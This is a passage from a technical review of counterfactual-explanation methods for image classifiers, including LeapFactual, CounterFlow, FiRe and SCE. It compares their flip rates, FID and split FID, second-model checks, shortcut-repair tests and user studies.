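A point moving along this line at constant speed has velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The network $v$ takes only $x_t$ and $t$ as input and learns to predict that velocity by minimising the squared error over many pairs. To use the network, a program starts at $x_0$ and takes small steps in the predicted direction. The steps involve no random draws, and $x_0$ can be noise or an image.

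*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a flow from random noise to the latent codes of images. The flow network also receives the label that the classifier being explained gave each image. To edit an image, LeapFactual first runs the flow backwards under the old label, which removes what the label can account for, such as the identity of a digit, and leaves the rest, such as the handwriting. It then runs the flow forwards under the new label. Repeating a smaller version of this edit until the classifier's answer changes produces a gradual blend of the two classes.

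LeapFactual doesn't use the classifier's gradient, so it can explain a system that only returns labels, even a human annotator. Cao and colleagues imitated a human annotator by using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label generated faces as smiling or not. Five leaps flipped 70.6% of the answers at an LPIPS of 0.149. Twenty leaps flipped 99.3% at 0.180, a fairly small increase in edit size given that random pairs of faces had an LPIPS of 0.555.

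An optional second stage keeps adding features of the new class after the classifier's answer has flipped. On handwritten digits, this raised the flip rate only from 98.7% to 99.1% and changed the digit's area more (a relative change of 0.23 instead of 0.17). But it made the edited images more useful as training data. Cao and colleagues trained a galaxy classifier on a fifth of the available data and then added edited images, labelled with their target class. Edits that stopped at the flip lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while edits from the second stage raised it to 82.4%. Evidently many images that had only just flipped did not yet look like their new class.

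The method in *CounterFlow* needs neither noise nor latent codes when it edits. Its flow runs straight from images of one class to images of another. During training, the program picks two classes, takes a batch of images from each and pairs every source image with the most similar target image, according to a pretrained encoder. The loss for each pair is

$$\left\| v(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \right\|^2 + \lambda\, t\, L_{\text{CE}}\left(f(x_t + \delta v),\, y_1\right)$$

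The first term trains the network on the path. The second applies cross-entropy for the target class $y_1$ after a short step $\delta$ along the predicted direction. The network also receives both class labels. Without them, only 8.6% of its edits reached the target class.

The main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The paper measures realism by computing FID against real images of the new class, and closeness by computing FID against images of the old class.

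| Method | Flip rate | FID, new class | FID, old class | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFlow | 100% | 62.5 | 117.0 | 1.7 billion |
| C3LT (the GAN method of Khorram and Li) | 99.0% | 115.0 | 153.4 | 3.9 billion |
| FastDiME | 16% | worst of the three | 175.6 | about 900 times CounterFlow's |

FID compares whole sets of images, so it is a weak measure of how close each edit is to its original. Replacing a frog image with a ship image that had nothing in common with it would hardly affect the score. The example pictures do keep the originals' backgrounds and colours, but the comparison does not measure the distance between each edit and its original.

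The paper's appendix varies the weight $\lambda$.

| Classification weight $\lambda$ | Flip rate | FID, new class | FID, old class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.9% | 67.6 | 112.9 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 62.5 | 117.0 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 66.8 | 119.8 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 74.0 | 121.8 |
| Classification loss only | 48.9% | 444.9 | 406.1 |

Over two thirds of the answers still flip without a classification loss, much as in the kidney scans of the previous section. A weight of 0.1 flips the rest, and higher weights only make the images worse. Surprisingly, the network trained only to flip answers (bottom row) flips the fewest. This is probably because training tests the classifier only after one short step from the straight line. When the network takes forty steps in a row with nothing to keep it near real images, it reaches points that training didn't cover.

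CounterFlow also reports that in most of its eleven illustrated examples, the classifier's answer changes early on the path. Most of the path therefore serves to make the image a believable member of the new class. The early flips may be partly due to the training loss, which rewards the target class all along the path, though more weakly near the start. They could also depend on faint changes that people can't see. Repeating the illustrations with $\lambda$ at zero would help to separate these explanations.

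One result suggests that faint changes were flipping the classifier's answer. When the researchers instead explained an adversarially trained classifier, the flip rate fell to 83.5%, but the FID for the new class improved to 55.7. A robust classifier doesn't respond to faint patterns, so only a substantial change to the image flips its answer.

Because the flip happens early, researchers also have to choose between showing people the image at the flip, which is closer to what the classifier reacted to, and the final image, which is easier to recognise. FiRe largely avoids this choice because it produces a fully denoised image after every update and can stop at the first one that is good enough.

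### What split FID corrects

FID gives small edits overly good scores because most of each edited picture is copied from a real one (see the first section). The effect is especially strong for faces, where the comparison set usually consists of the original images, so unedited copies would get a perfect score of zero.

Jeanneret and colleagues proposed split FID in the ACE paper to remove this advantage. They randomly divide the photographs into two halves, edit one half and compare it with the unedited other half, then average the scores over ten repeats. The comparison set never contains the original of an edited picture, so untouched copies would score above zero, at about the FID between two random halves of the photographs.

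Zeng and colleagues showed how much this matters by testing a simple version of FiRe and then adding one component at a time, again on smiles in CelebA-HQ.

| Version | Flip rate | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guided update | 41.6% | 27.4 | 38.5 |
| 15 updates, falling noise | 90.3% | 31.5 | 42.2 |
| 15 updates, fixed noise | 95.2% | 19.1 | 30.2 |
| + masks in the style of MaskDiME | 93.7% | 9.4 | 25.8 |
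| FiRe's own masks instead | 99.9% | 4.0 | 24.3 |
| + fading guidance | 99.9% | 3.5 | 22.9 |
| + early stopping | 99.9% | 2.0 | 17.9 |

FiRe's masks cut FID by 79% compared with the unmasked version at fixed noise, but they cut split FID by only 20%. Most of the apparent gain in realism came from pasting parts of the original image back in. Early stopping lowered split FID by another 22%, so by this measure it improved realism about as much as the masks did.

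Even split FID can largely miss local flaws. Most pixels still come from real photographs, so an ugly mouth in an otherwise perfect face changes the score only slightly. FID also tends to be higher for small samples. FiRe's split FID for smiles is 17.9 on CelebA-HQ and 3.1 on the larger CelebA collection, and much of that difference may be unrelated to the quality of the edits. Finally, DiME and ACE leave out failed edits when they compute FID, so a method that succeeds only on easy images is scored only on those images.

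### Results on faces

The next table gives the scores that Zeng and colleagues report for the smile attribute on CelebA, at 128 by 128 pixels. It lists ACE once with each of its two distance terms.

| Method | Flip rate | Face similarity | Attributes changed | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (2022) | 97.2% | 0.73 | 3.72 | 3.17 | 4.89 |
| ACE, L1 (2023) | 97.6% | 0.87 | 2.94 | 1.27 | 3.97 |
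| ACE, L2 (2023) | 84.3% | 0.87 | 2.77 | 1.90 | 4.56 |
| FastDiME (2023) | 99.0% | 0.76 | 3.12 | 4.18 | 6.13 |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 100% | 0.91 | 2.78 | 0.71 | 3.29 |
| FiRe (2026) | 100% | 0.93 | 1.71 | 0.69 | 3.14 |

Realism has improved greatly since the GANs. On the age task, FID fell from 53.4 with Singla and colleagues' generator to 4.15 with DiME and 0.73 with FiRe. FastDiME is faster than DiME, but at the expense of slightly worse realism. MaskDiME and FiRe are nearly equal in realism, and the clearest difference between them is that FiRe changes fewer attributes.

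Changing fewer attributes isn't always better, though. Jeanneret and colleagues showed in the DiME paper that face attributes are often correlated in the data, so an edit that adds a smile may properly change other attributes too. FiRe also shifts the classifier's output less than MaskDiME does, scoring 0.57 against 0.87 on a −1 to 1 measure of that shift. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to stopping at the first sufficient edit. When they turned early stopping off on CelebA-HQ, the score rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.66.

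FiRe produced 1,000 of these edits in 6.4 minutes. It was about three times as fast as MaskDiME and used an eighth of the computation. Guo and colleagues had made MaskDiME over 30 times faster than DiME. For larger, 512-by-512-pixel photographs, Luu and colleagues report 184 seconds per image for ACE, 150 for their own method and 52 for DVCE.

FiRe's times leave out training. Its clean-image network took 20.4 hours to train on four graphics cards for CelebA, whereas MaskDiME can use an existing diffusion model. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 edits, so it would need to produce almost 100,000 edits to make up for the training time.

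### Why one method scores so differently across datasets

FastDiME flips 99% of answers about smiles and 100% in a test that removes pacemakers from chest X-rays, but only 16% on CIFAR-10. The first two tasks require changing only one small area, while turning a CIFAR-10 frog into a ship means redrawing most of the picture. FastDiME discourages such large changes by starting from a partly noised original, penalising distance from the original and masking its edits. *CounterFlow* leaves MaskDiME out of its comparison because masks conflict with a task in which the whole image may have to change, an objection that also applies to FastDiME.

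Untuned settings may account for the rest. DiME flipped 41% of the answers on CelebA-HQ with its default settings and 97% after Jeanneret and colleagues increased the guidance strength. The best they achieved on street scenes was 90.5%. Guo and colleagues chose MaskDiME's guidance strength separately for each dataset by looking at the resulting pictures, with values from 6.5 for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, to 14 for street scenes. A single strength can't suit every dataset because the size of the gradient depends on the classifier, its confidence and the resolution. *CounterFlow* used FastDiME's official code and mentions no retuning, so the 16% isn't necessarily the most FastDiME could achieve.

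Even on the same dataset, results depend on who ran the test. The first column below gives flip rates for the L1 version of ACE, taken from Zeng and colleagues for faces and from Luu and colleagues for animals. The second column gives the rates from a new run in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*.

| Task | ACE, listed | ACE, new run |
|---|---|---|
| Smile, CelebA-HQ | 95.0% | 77.5% |
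| Age, CelebA-HQ | 95.0% | 63.5% |
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 85.0% | 80.0% |

The two figures of exactly 95.0% probably come from the ACE paper's statement that all its versions succeed at least 95% of the time, rather than from separate measurements of each task. The new run's figures for animals are all multiples of one thirtieth, so that test may have used only about 30 images per pair, in which case its figures could easily be off by several points.

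The zebra result also shows that the distance term affects how often ACE changes the model's answer. ACE flipped 47% of these answers with L1 and 81% with L2. Stripes cover most of an animal, and an L1 penalty discourages changes to so many pixels. On CelebA faces, however, L1 flipped more answers than L2 (97.6% against 84.3%), so neither distance is better in general.

Even on the same photographs, how often a method changes the model's answer depends on the attribute. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), ACE flipped 99% of the answers about smiles but 51% of those about blond hair, and only 3.4% on images with a planted shortcut. Changing hair colour means altering a larger area than changing a smile. ACE's filter adds only light noise, so the original colour of a large area is easy to recover, and the denoiser tends to restore it.

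## Tests that expose invisible or misplaced edits

An edit can score very well on flip rate, pixel distance and FID without explaining anything. For example, the faint noise on the yellow bus flips the answer with a far smaller L2 distance than painting the bus white, and it should barely change FID.

Misplaced edits are harder to notice. A classifier might call faces "smiling" mainly because of a copyright tag in the corner and only slightly because of the mouth. Adding a convincing smile may still change the answer and hide the classifier's reliance on the tag, just as white paint on the bus could hide reliance on a watermark.

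*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) tested the usual measures. They all behaved as intended on a simple artificial dataset, but on handwritten digits and faces they often gave good scores to tiny, unrealistic edits that worked on only one model.

### Asking a second model

Any competent classifier should detect a visible edit, such as a bus repainted white, but noise calculated from one network's gradient often depends on that network's exact weights. Several papers therefore test the edited image on a second model. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* uses several other classifiers trained on the same data and counts how often they agree with the explained one. It calls this a cheap but imperfect substitute for human judgement. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) adapts the test to models that output a number by measuring the average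 gap between the explained model's predictions and the second model's.

The result depends on how the second model was trained. One trained on untagged faces would reject an edit that works by removing the copyright tag, although a developer needs to see that edit. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by distilling the second model from the first. A new network with different starting weights learns to reproduce the explained model's outputs, so if the explained model relies on the tag, the copy should too. The non-adversarial rate is the share of edits that flip the copy's answer, among those that flip the explained model's answer.

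### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Bender and colleagues also needed cases where they knew what the classifier relied on, so they planted shortcuts in three datasets. In the first, a copyright tag correlates with smiling faces. The second, Square, shows a small square on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but in the training data the background's brightness correlates with it, and the classifier learns to use the background instead. The third is a subset of the tissue-image collection Camelyon17, chosen so that all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

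They compared their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), with the diffusion methods ACE, DiME and FastDiME. On tagged faces with a ResNet-18 classifier, DiME flipped 88.5% of the answers, but only 12.4% of those flips survived in the second model. SCE flipped 94.0%, and all of them survived.

The non-adversarial rate leaves out failed attempts, so a method that rarely flips the model's answer can still score 100%. Each cell in the table gives the flip rate, followed by the share of all attempts that flipped both models' answers, which is the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate.

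| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, no tag | 99.0 / 97.0 | 100.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 75.0 |
| Blond hair | 51.0 / 41.0 | 92.0 / 59.0 | 75.0 / 39.2 | 91.0 / 89.0 |
| Smile, with tag | 34.0 / 19.0 | 88.5 / 11.0 | 57.5 / 8.5 | 94.0 / 94.0 |
| Same, vision transformer | 59.0 / 32.2 | 90.0 / 14.0 | 75.0 / 8.0 | 66.5 / 42.5 |
| Square | 3.4 / 3.4 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 24.0 / 8.8 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
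| Camelyon17 | 56.5 / 16.5 | 93.0 / 41.5 | 77.5 / 46.5 | 53.0 / 53.0 |

SCE has the lowest flip rate of the four methods on untagged smiles (81%) and on Camelyon17 (53%). After the check, it is still last on untagged smiles, well behind ACE, but it is slightly ahead of FastDiME on Camelyon17, where all its flips survived. Its advantage is largest where there is a planted shortcut or where the edit has to cover a large area, such as hair.

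A second measure tests for misplaced edits. For the feature that the classifier mostly relies on, it divides how often the edits mainly change that feature by how often that feature decides the classifier's answer. A score of 100 means the two rates match. On Square, SCE scored 103.9, ACE 36.7, FastDiME 7.4 and DiME 0. On the tagged faces, FastDiME scored 86.6 and SCE 81.7, but about 85% of FastDiME's flips failed in the second model, so the two measures detect different faults.

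### How the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer works

A diffusion model alone does not rule out realistic adversarial examples like those of Stutz and colleagues. SCE is meant to avoid getting stuck on them.

1. Before the search, SCE trains a smoothed copy of the classifier.
2. It adds noise to the current image, denoises it with a diffusion model, and moves the image along the smoothed copy's gradient, carried back through the denoising.
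3. It undoes any change to features that an earlier counterfactual for the same image already altered. This is the diversity lock.
4. It restores the original wherever the image has changed only a little. This is the sparsity step.
5. It stops once the original classifier's answer has changed, and otherwise returns to step 2.

Smoothing in the literal sense would mean averaging the classifier's gradient over many nearby images at every step, which takes too much compute. Training a copy with a smoother gradient is a cheaper way to get a similar effect. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, a successor that searches with a ready-made image generator, write out the loss for this copy $\hat{f}$:

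$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\hat{f}(x) \,\|\, f(x)\right) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{MixUp}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term makes the copy match the explained classifier $f$. The second, MixUp, trains the copy on blends of two images, with answers blended in the same proportions, so its output changes evenly from one image to the other. The third term discourages extreme confidence, and the last is adversarial training. The copy also uses smooth activation functions.

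SCE's smoothed copy determines the direction of the edit, so a second model influences the explanation, much as in DVCE. The influence should be smaller in SCE because the copy is trained on the original classifier's outputs, and that classifier determines when the edit stops.

ACE restores unchanged regions only once, after its search, which can undo part of the edit that flipped the answer. SCE restores them at every step, so its search has to find an edit that still flips the answer after restoration. Bender and colleagues prefer a few decisive changes to the smallest possible distance from the original image. For a face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", they would rather change the mouth clearly than make faint changes to unrelated pixels that have the same effect.

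In the paper's example, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the lock stops the second from changing it, and the sparsity step lets the second remove the hat without also changing the background. For a blond-hair classifier, SCE produced one image with darker hair and another with altered male or female features, which suggests that the classifier also relies on gender.

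### Removing one part at a time

Bender and colleagues tested each part of SCE on Square by switching it off. "Gain" is the result of a repair test described below.

| Version | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant feature | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| No diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| No sparsity step | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
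| No smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| No diversity lock | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

Without smoothing, the search almost never flips the answer, probably because the classifier's gradient is nearly flat around most images. Without the diffusion model, more than half of the edits that flip the classifier's answer fail to flip the second model's. The sparsity step also matters for diversity, because if the first edit changes both the square and the background, the lock leaves little for the second edit to change. The lock hardly affects the repair, perhaps because this classifier has only one shortcut to find.

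Square also suits SCE unusually well. The square and the background occupy separate regions, so resetting one region isolates one feature. By contrast, features such as a person's sex or the staining of a tissue sample are spread over the whole image.

Zeid and Bender tested the smoothing on real photographs. Of the edits that flipped a hair-colour classifier's answer, 44.4% also changed the second model's answer when they were made with the classifier's ordinary gradient, and 86.7% when they were made with the smoothed copy's gradient. But the second model was trained in much the same way as the smoothed copy, so edits that work on one are likely to work on the other. SmoothGrad, which averages the original classifier's gradient over noisy versions of the image and needs no copy, reached 80.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from smoothing and not from the resemblance between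 the two models.

### The repair test

If an edit has exposed a shortcut, it should help to remove it. Bender and colleagues test this with a simulated user who knows the right answers. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, an October 2026 follow-up with the same lead author, describes the procedure in more detail. If an edit changed the feature that really defines the class, the user discards it. If it changed only the shortcut, the image goes into the training data under its original label. A face that stopped counting as "smiling" when its tag disappeared, for example, returns with the label "smiling". The classifier then trains again, and the gain is the share of its errors that disappear on test images without the planted correlation:

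$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

A rise from 60% to 88% is thus a gain of 70%. Invisible noise should do poorly here because it leaves the tag in place, so the classifier learns nothing about the tag.

| Gain, in percent | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces, ResNet-18 | 37.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 7.0 | −3.8 | 16.3 | 22.0 |
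| Square, 2025 | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |
| Square, October 2026 | 38.8 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 90.6 |

The last row comes from the follow-up, which ran Square again with four random seeds. SCE's result held up, but DiME and FastDiME did far better than in 2025, and ACE's gain varied so much between seeds that its standard deviation equalled its mean. SCE still comes first, but its lead over the next best method fell from 84 points to about 21.

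In the same run, DiME flipped both models on only 8.0% of the images and still removed more than two thirds of the errors. On a dataset this simple, a few good edits seem to be enough, so a high gain doesn't mean most edits are good. The test also gives no credit for an edit that correctly shows a classifier relying on the right feature, because the simulated user discards it.

### Edits that fool both models

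The second-model check assumes that noise made to fool one network won't fool another. But some adversarial patterns carry over to every classifier trained on the same data, and the check can't detect these, as noted in the October 2026 follow-up. In a random sample of 16 faces, SCE often flipped the answer by adding mask-like shapes and textures that no real face has. According to the follow-up, such edits partly explain SCE's high second-model scores on faces.

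The 2025 paper had already shown edits of this kind. To make a smiling face "not smiling", SCE either covered the smile with heavy make-up or drew a black outline around the face and left the smile unchanged. Bender and colleagues describe both as ways of reducing the smile, but the outline may instead be a pattern that happens to change both networks' answers.

On faces where blond hair is correlated with being female, Zeid and Bender report that 98.9% of SCE's flips survived in the second model, against 19.5% of DiME's, yet the repair gain was larger for DiME (21.7) than for SCE (15.0). The October run reversed that order, with gains of 23.4 for SCE and 16.0 for DiME. All four gains appear to come from single runs, so differences of this size are weak evidence that either method repairs better.

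### A distance based on robust features

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, still look for the nearest image but measure nearness differently. They argue that a suitable distance can separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, which Browne and Swift had denied. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), measures distance using a network whose adversarial training makes it respond little to faint noise. PCG then searches for a geodesic, a shortest path on a curved surface, through the images that a generator can produce.

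If $x_0, \dots, x_T$ are the images along the path and $h_k$ gives the features in layer $k$ of the robust network, the cost of the path is

$$E = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t} \left\| h_k(x_{i+1}) - h_k(x_i) \right\|_2^2$$

where $w_k$ corrects for the size of the layer and $\delta t = 1/T$. Squaring favours gradual change. One jump of size 1 contributes 1 to the sum of squares, while ten steps of 0.1 contribute 0.1 in total.

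PCG works backwards compared with most searches.

1. It encodes the original, say a cat, and an arbitrary real image of the target class, say a dog, and places a row of latent codes between them.
2. It keeps both ends fixed and adjusts the codes in between to lower $E$.
3. It releases the dog end and lowers $E + \lambda L_{\text{CE}}$, where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss at that end. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps.
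4. At the same intervals, it finds the image on the path that is nearest to the cat and already counts as a dog, makes it the new end, and fills in the gaps.

PCG minimizes a loss that depends on every image on the path, so the local gradient alone can't lead it to a strange image near the start. Most of the final image's realism probably comes from beginning with a real image of a dog.

The main baseline, REVISE, adjusts a single latent code to reduce a weighted sum of pixel distance and classification loss. It was designed for tabular data, and Zaher and colleagues ran it with the same image generator as PCG. VSGD drops the distance term, and RSGD-C measures its steps using the features of the classifier being explained. Robust FID and robust LPIPS are FID and LPIPS computed with an adversarially trained network. Both versions of FID compare the edits with real images of the target class.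 The results are for photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals.

| Method | L2 | Robust distance | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS | Robust LPIPS | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 98% |
| VSGD | 1.49 | 2.90 | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 92% |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 1.75 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 94% |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 95% |

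REVISE is the best of the four methods by L2 and flip rate, but its images are almost nine times as far from the originals as PCG's by robust distance. Its FID rises from 18.5 on the ordinary version to 50.1 on the robust one, which means little by itself because the two versions use different networks. But REVISE's FID is 2.2 times PCG's on the ordinary version and 5.5 times PCG's on the robust one. Zaher and colleagues say that robust measures reveal failures that the standard ones hide. This is true of L2, but PCG is already first and REVISE well behind on ordinary FID and LPIPS.

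They also say that their metric counts changes in adversarial directions as large, but its formula implies the opposite for invisible noise. The formula measures a change by how far it moves the robust features, and invisible noise hardly moves the features of a robust network. The metric would therefore count an invisible edit as very small, which is correct as a measure of what people see. REVISE's large robust distance, like its LPIPS of 0.85, suggests visible distortion.

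Robust FID is better suited to catching invisible noise, because a cat image with such noise added still registers as a cat in the robust features, far from the real dogs used for comparison. Zaher and colleagues' semantic margin applies the same test to single images. It finds the 16 nearest training images of the target class and the 16 nearest of other classes, then subtracts the average distance to the target-class images from the average distance to the others. A positive margin means the edited image is closer to real examples of its new class than to those of other classes. The average margin was 0.74 for PCG and −0.48 for REVISE.

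A better distance doesn't remove the trade-off between the three aims. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.0001, PCG's edits were tiny (LPIPS 0.05), but only 37% of the endpoints still belonged to the target class after the search. With $\lambda$ fixed at 4, 87% did and FID fell from 11.8 to 7.4, but LPIPS rose to 0.51. Raising $\lambda$ gradually from 0.0001 kept 95% in the target class, with an LPIPS of 0.21 and an FID of 8.4. PCG takes 3.4 minutes per image, about twice as long as VSGD.

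### Ugly edits that reveal a flaw

The two papers disagree about what makes a counterfactual good. Bender and colleagues argue that an explanation should above all describe the classifier correctly, so a crude image that exposes a shortcut is more useful than a beautiful one that hides it. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also cites work that prioritizes faithfulness to the model over plausibility.

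PCG's measures can penalise the edit that Bender and colleagues want. Suppose a classifier calls any picture with a watermark a dog. Adding a watermark to a picture of a cat changes the answer and shows why it changed, but the image still shows a cat, so its semantic margin is negative and its robust FID against real dogs is poor. Turning the cat into a convincing dog scores well on both measures but hides the classifier's reliance on the watermark. Zaher and colleagues test ordinary classifiers of animals, faces and leaves, without a planted shortcut, so their results can't show which of the two edits PCG would make. PCG's starting point makes the convincing dog more likely, unless the example dog has a watermark.

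The argument for unrealistic edits is strongest when someone already knows what the flaw is. On a tagged face, a smear over the tag is clearly informative. A black outline around an ordinary face could show that the classifier relies on an odd feature, or it could be an adversarial pattern, and the lack of realism makes the two harder to tell apart. Realism therefore matters even to a developer who only wants to find flaws, because it leaves fewer possible interpretations.

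The October 2026 follow-up nevertheless drops FID, LPIPS and pixel distance, for the familiar reasons that FID measures whole sets of images and distance scores favor many small, scattered changes. It relies first on the repair test and then on unselected example images, and it acknowledges that a blinded study with people has not yet been done.

### Researchers who design both the method and the measure

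Bender and colleagues gave SCE a lock that makes two counterfactuals differ, and then scored methods on how much two counterfactuals differ. None of the other methods has such a mechanism, so SCE was bound to score best. Zaher and colleagues' method, PCG, minimises a robust distance, and they then report robust distances. They used an Inception-V3 for scoring and a ResNet-50 to guide the search, but both networks are robust, and PCG exploits robustness while the methods it is compared with don't.

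All the tests of SCE described here also come from papers with Sidney Bender as an author. The follow-up shows how the choice of measure can change with the method. It introduces a new explainer, DiDAE, and ranks the methods first by gain. DiDAE leads on gain in two of three datasets, while SCE leads on more of the second-model scores. The follow-up also notes that the network used to score diversity, sparsity and bias on faces learned from the same labels as DiDAE's directions, which favours DiDAE.

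The results are still useful. The follow-up criticises SCE, its lead author's earlier method, but still reports that SCE does best on Square. The repair test is harder to bias than the other measures because its last step measures accuracy on real images that no explainer has seen. But the large changes in DiME's and FastDiME's results on Square show how much a rival's score can depend on the set-up. A comparison run by a group with no method of its own would be more useful than another measure.

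### Planted and natural shortcuts

A planted shortcut is easier to find than most natural ones. The copyright tag always looks much the same and sits in the same corner. In the follow-up's versions of Square and the blond-hair task, the shortcut predicts the label in 98% of the training images. A natural shortcut may be weaker, spread over the image, mixed up with the real feature, or too rare for the diffusion model to have learned to generate.

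The follow-up tried both kinds. DiDAE edits one feature at a time in the representation of a large pretrained model and counts the edits that both flip the classifier and move the intended feature. For the planted case, the researchers filtered the training photographs so that jets of water appeared with fireboats but not with lifeboats. The water jet ranked first, with 92 confirmed flips. After the repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on boats without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on boats with one, as expected if the classifier had been relying on the jet.

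The natural case used an unaltered set of freight and passenger car images. DiDAE ranked rail tracks second, with 40 confirmed flips, and graffiti third. Earlier work had reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The evidence is much weaker this time. The edits often redrew the whole scene instead of adding rails, and the paper's first author decided which features were spurious. The classifier had misjudged only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Repair raised the average accuracy over four groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, a gain of 0.8 points, and correcting the one misjudged freight car would alone have added 0.9 points.

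Tests with planted shortcuts also can't measure false alarms properly. The researchers know that the tag should appear among the explanations, but they don't have a complete list of what else the classifier learned. An edit that changes something other than the tag may reveal a second, natural shortcut, or it may be a false alarm.

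## What people learn from the edited images

The simulated user in the repair test already knows which features define each class. Real people often don't, and they can overlook or misread a change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user evaluation, and about 7% compared one method with another. It also reports that there were few tests on images and that most of them had serious flaws. In one, 26 people scored 77.8% with counterfactual regions highlighted, 74.3% with ordinary highlighting and 71.1% with no explanation, but with so few people the differences could be due to chance.

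### Predicting the model's answer

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, tested this with a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their generator is a CycleGAN, with one network that turns healthy lungs into diseased ones and another that does the reverse. Besides the cycle loss, training uses an identity loss, which penalises a network for changing an image that already belongs to its target class. Mertes and colleagues added a loss from the explained classifier,

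$$L_{\text{pred}} = \left\| C(G(x)) - (0, 1) \right\|_2^2$$

where $C$ returns the probabilities of the old and new diagnoses. The cycle loss has a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1. With the added loss, 94.7% of the edits flipped the diagnosis, compared with 37.8% for an ordinary CycleGAN. On handwritten digits, an ordinary CycleGAN had flipped nearly every answer without the classifier's help, so that result doesn't carry over to X-rays.

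The study had 118 participants, eight of whom reported any experience in health care. Each participant saw one kind of explanation: an edited X-ray, a LIME heat map (which marks whole patches) or an LRP heat map (which scores single pixels). They predicted the classifier's diagnosis for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misdiagnosed. A slider blended the original X-ray into the explanation, and participants learned the classifier's actual answer after each prediction. The group that saw edited X-rays predicted much better than either heat-map group, by about 1.5 standard deviations.

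However, the slider revealed the classifier's answer. The edit nearly always moves towards the opposite diagnosis, so if it clears a cloudy lung, the classifier almost certainly predicted pneumonia. Participants could learn this rule from the feedback without learning anything about the classifier, and a heat map offers no such clue. The study also had no group without an explanation, so the results can't show whether the heat maps helped at all.

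Better evidence comes from a later task, in which participants described in their own words what the classifier relies on. Annotators then checked whether the descriptions mentioned the cloudiness or clarity of the lungs. The group with edited X-rays again did better, scoring 0.85 standard deviations above the LRP group and 0.66 above the LIME group. Participants with heat maps often named organs or regions instead. The dataset defines the disease by cloudiness, so the scoring assumes that the classifier relies on cloudiness too. A participant who had spotted a shortcut would have received no credit for it.

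*Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* avoids the problem with the slider by testing people on a new photograph. Crowd workers saw a VQA model answer a question about one image, and most groups then saw two more examples of its answers. The workers then predicted whether the model would answer the original question correctly about a different image. To make the edited examples, a GAN filled in a box covering 10% to 20% of the picture, which usually removed an object. One box covered a region important to the question, and the other covered an unimportant region.

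| Examples shown | Workers' accuracy when the model was right | Workers' accuracy when it was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Random images and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Edits placed by human annotations | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Edits placed by the model's attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Other real photographs, same question | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

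The average keeps people from scoring well by always predicting that the model will be right. By that measure, edits placed using human annotations beat random examples by only 1.5 points. That is about 1.7 standard errors even when all predictions are treated as independent, and they aren't, because each worker made up to 20. The random examples also came with different questions, so some of the gain may come from seeing the model answer the same question again.

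Edits placed using human annotations were the only examples that clearly helped people predict the model's mistakes, while real photographs mainly helped them recognise when the model would be right. These edits need a person to mark the important regions, and the fully automatic version did worse than random examples.

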